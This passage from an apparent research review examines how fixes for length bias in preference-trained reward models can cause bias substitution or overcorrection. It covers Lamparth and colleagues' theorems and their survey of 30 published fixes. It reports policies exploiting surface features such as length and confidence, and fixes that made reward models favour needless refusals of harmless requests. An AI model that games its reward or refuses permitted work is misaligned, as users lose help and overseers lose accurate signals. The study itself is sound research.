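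The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence, and they didn't count refusals, which would also lower accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and most changes at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

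Lu and colleagues found no such harm to TruthfulQA scores from length-regularised DPO. The two results don't conflict, because they came from different algorithms, models and tests.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, many of them written by other models. They might confirm that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answer. But training then moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and features can be correlated differently in those answers.

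Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't always reveal the outcome. They describe each answer by three numbers, which we can think of as length, a second surface feature such as confidence, and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the fix removes length from it. In the test set the three numbers vary independently, so the fix looks perfect.

The outcome of training also depends on the starting policy. If its answers follow a normal distribution in which each number has a variance of 1, removing length from the reward changes the average of either other number by:

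change = − (its correlation with length in the starting policy's answers) / β

The table applies this to four starting policies, with β = 1.

| Second feature's correlation with length | Quality's correlation with length | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
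| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

For the last starting policy, longer answers tend to be better, so a policy that stops favoring length also produces worse answers. The reward, the fix and the test set are identical in all four cases, so every score computed from the test set is too, even if the testers know the true quality of each test answer.

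Here, "substitution" means any change in another surface feature, up or down, so the second feature's decrease counts. This doesn't weaken the proof, since reversing the sign of that correlation would make the feature increase instead.

The theorem shows only that a fixed test can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies did after PPO. Such tests are therefore informative, but they can mislead in individual cases. Among Ivison and colleagues' four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average, though the four policies differed by only 1.2 points. The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, developers can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to answers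 with high rewards, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

Post-hoc reward calibration shows how a fix can pass one test and fail another. The method estimates how reward rises with length across a large set of answers and subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, which then picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between. On school mathematics, calibration reduced the accuracy of the answers selected by AllenAI's reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

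### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that looking at the trained policies' own answers is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train two policies from the same starting model, one with the fix and one without it. Picking the best of many answers with each reward model is a cheaper substitute.
2. Have both policies answer the same prompts.
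3. Compare the true quality of their answers, and compare every surface feature on a list drawn up in advance.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model. They include sycophancy because it can vary with length. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A reward for brevity might therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty in the Llama experiment had no clear effect on it.

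This second theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since quality and the other features define the outcomes. However, true quality is hard to measure. In the Llama experiment, for example, a team that relied on MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. The list of features may also be incomplete, and the procedure can rule out substitution only among the listed features.

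### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found none that reported all this evidence. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, twelve reported better policies without tracking enough other features, and the other thirteen didn't isolate the fix's effect on policy quality. Many of the fixes may still work well, even though the evidence for them is incomplete.

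Two of the five fixes with signs of harm looked better in their original papers. Removing a length direction, as Fein and colleagues did, improved the AlpacaEval answers that four reward models selected but worsened those that AllenAI's selected. With length-regularised DPO, the win rate on TL;DR summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, whereas Park and colleagues had reported that it wasn't.

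Six of the 30 works propose changes to the data. Three are length balancing, *RRM* and Crome. The others are counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited preference pairs; HelpSteer, which has raters score several qualities separately; and patterning, which weights some pairs more than others. The table shows what the survey reports about policies trained with each. The win rates are length-controlled and compare training without and with the fix.

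| Change to the data | Effect on the policy | Other features tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length balancing | Better on Stack, worse on RLCD | None |
| *RRM* | Win rate 33.5% → 52.5% | Length |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Win rate 19.0% → 37.2% | None |
| Crome | Win rate 52.4% → 59.9% | Length, refusals |
| HelpSteer | Not isolated | None |
| Patterning | No policy trained | None |

Length is one of the features that *RRM* targets, so tracking it doesn't reveal side effects. Crome comes closest to the standard. Using its reward model to pick the best of several answers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the six measured confidence in the policy's answers.

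Two results suggest that changes to the data can cause the same kinds of problems as a penalty. When another group retested length balancing, the policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before PPO to 125, and a GPT-4o judge preferred the policy trained on unbalanced data. With patterning, the reward model's accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. Patterning's developers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight may have weakened a preference for length, but it also made the reward model favour needless refusals.

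### Rationales that praise brevity

None of the 30 is a rationale method, and Lamparth and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't strictly cover rationale methods, because it applies to edits made directly to a reward, including the implicit reward in DPO. They expect the same conclusion for fixes that change the data and retrain the policy, but they don't prove it. Their three-step comparison does apply to rationale methods, because it needs only the answers of two policies.

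The main weakness of a length penalty is that it deducts the same amount for every token. With λ = 8, the roughly nine tokens in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lower the score by about 0.7 points, whether or not the doubt is justified. In principle, a rationale can avoid this weakness because it can include both criticism of an answer's repetition and credit for admitting doubt.

Mistral's printed rationales for the Orca pairs weren't that careful. Because they criticize detail, a policy trained on them could learn to drop caveats along with padding. Rationale-DPO's slightly higher TriviaQA scores are mildly reassuring, but Just and colleagues didn't measure how often the answers contained hedges or how confident they sounded.

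Counts of supported and unsupported claims revealed the side effect of Mask-DPO, and similar counts would show what a policy leaves out when it learns from rationales that praise brevity. If it mostly drops repetition, its answers should contain as many supported claims as before in fewer words, but if it drops useful detail, the number of supported claims will fall. Lost caveats wouldn't change either count, so a test would also need to record how often the policy hedges and whether it hedges on the claims that are wrong.
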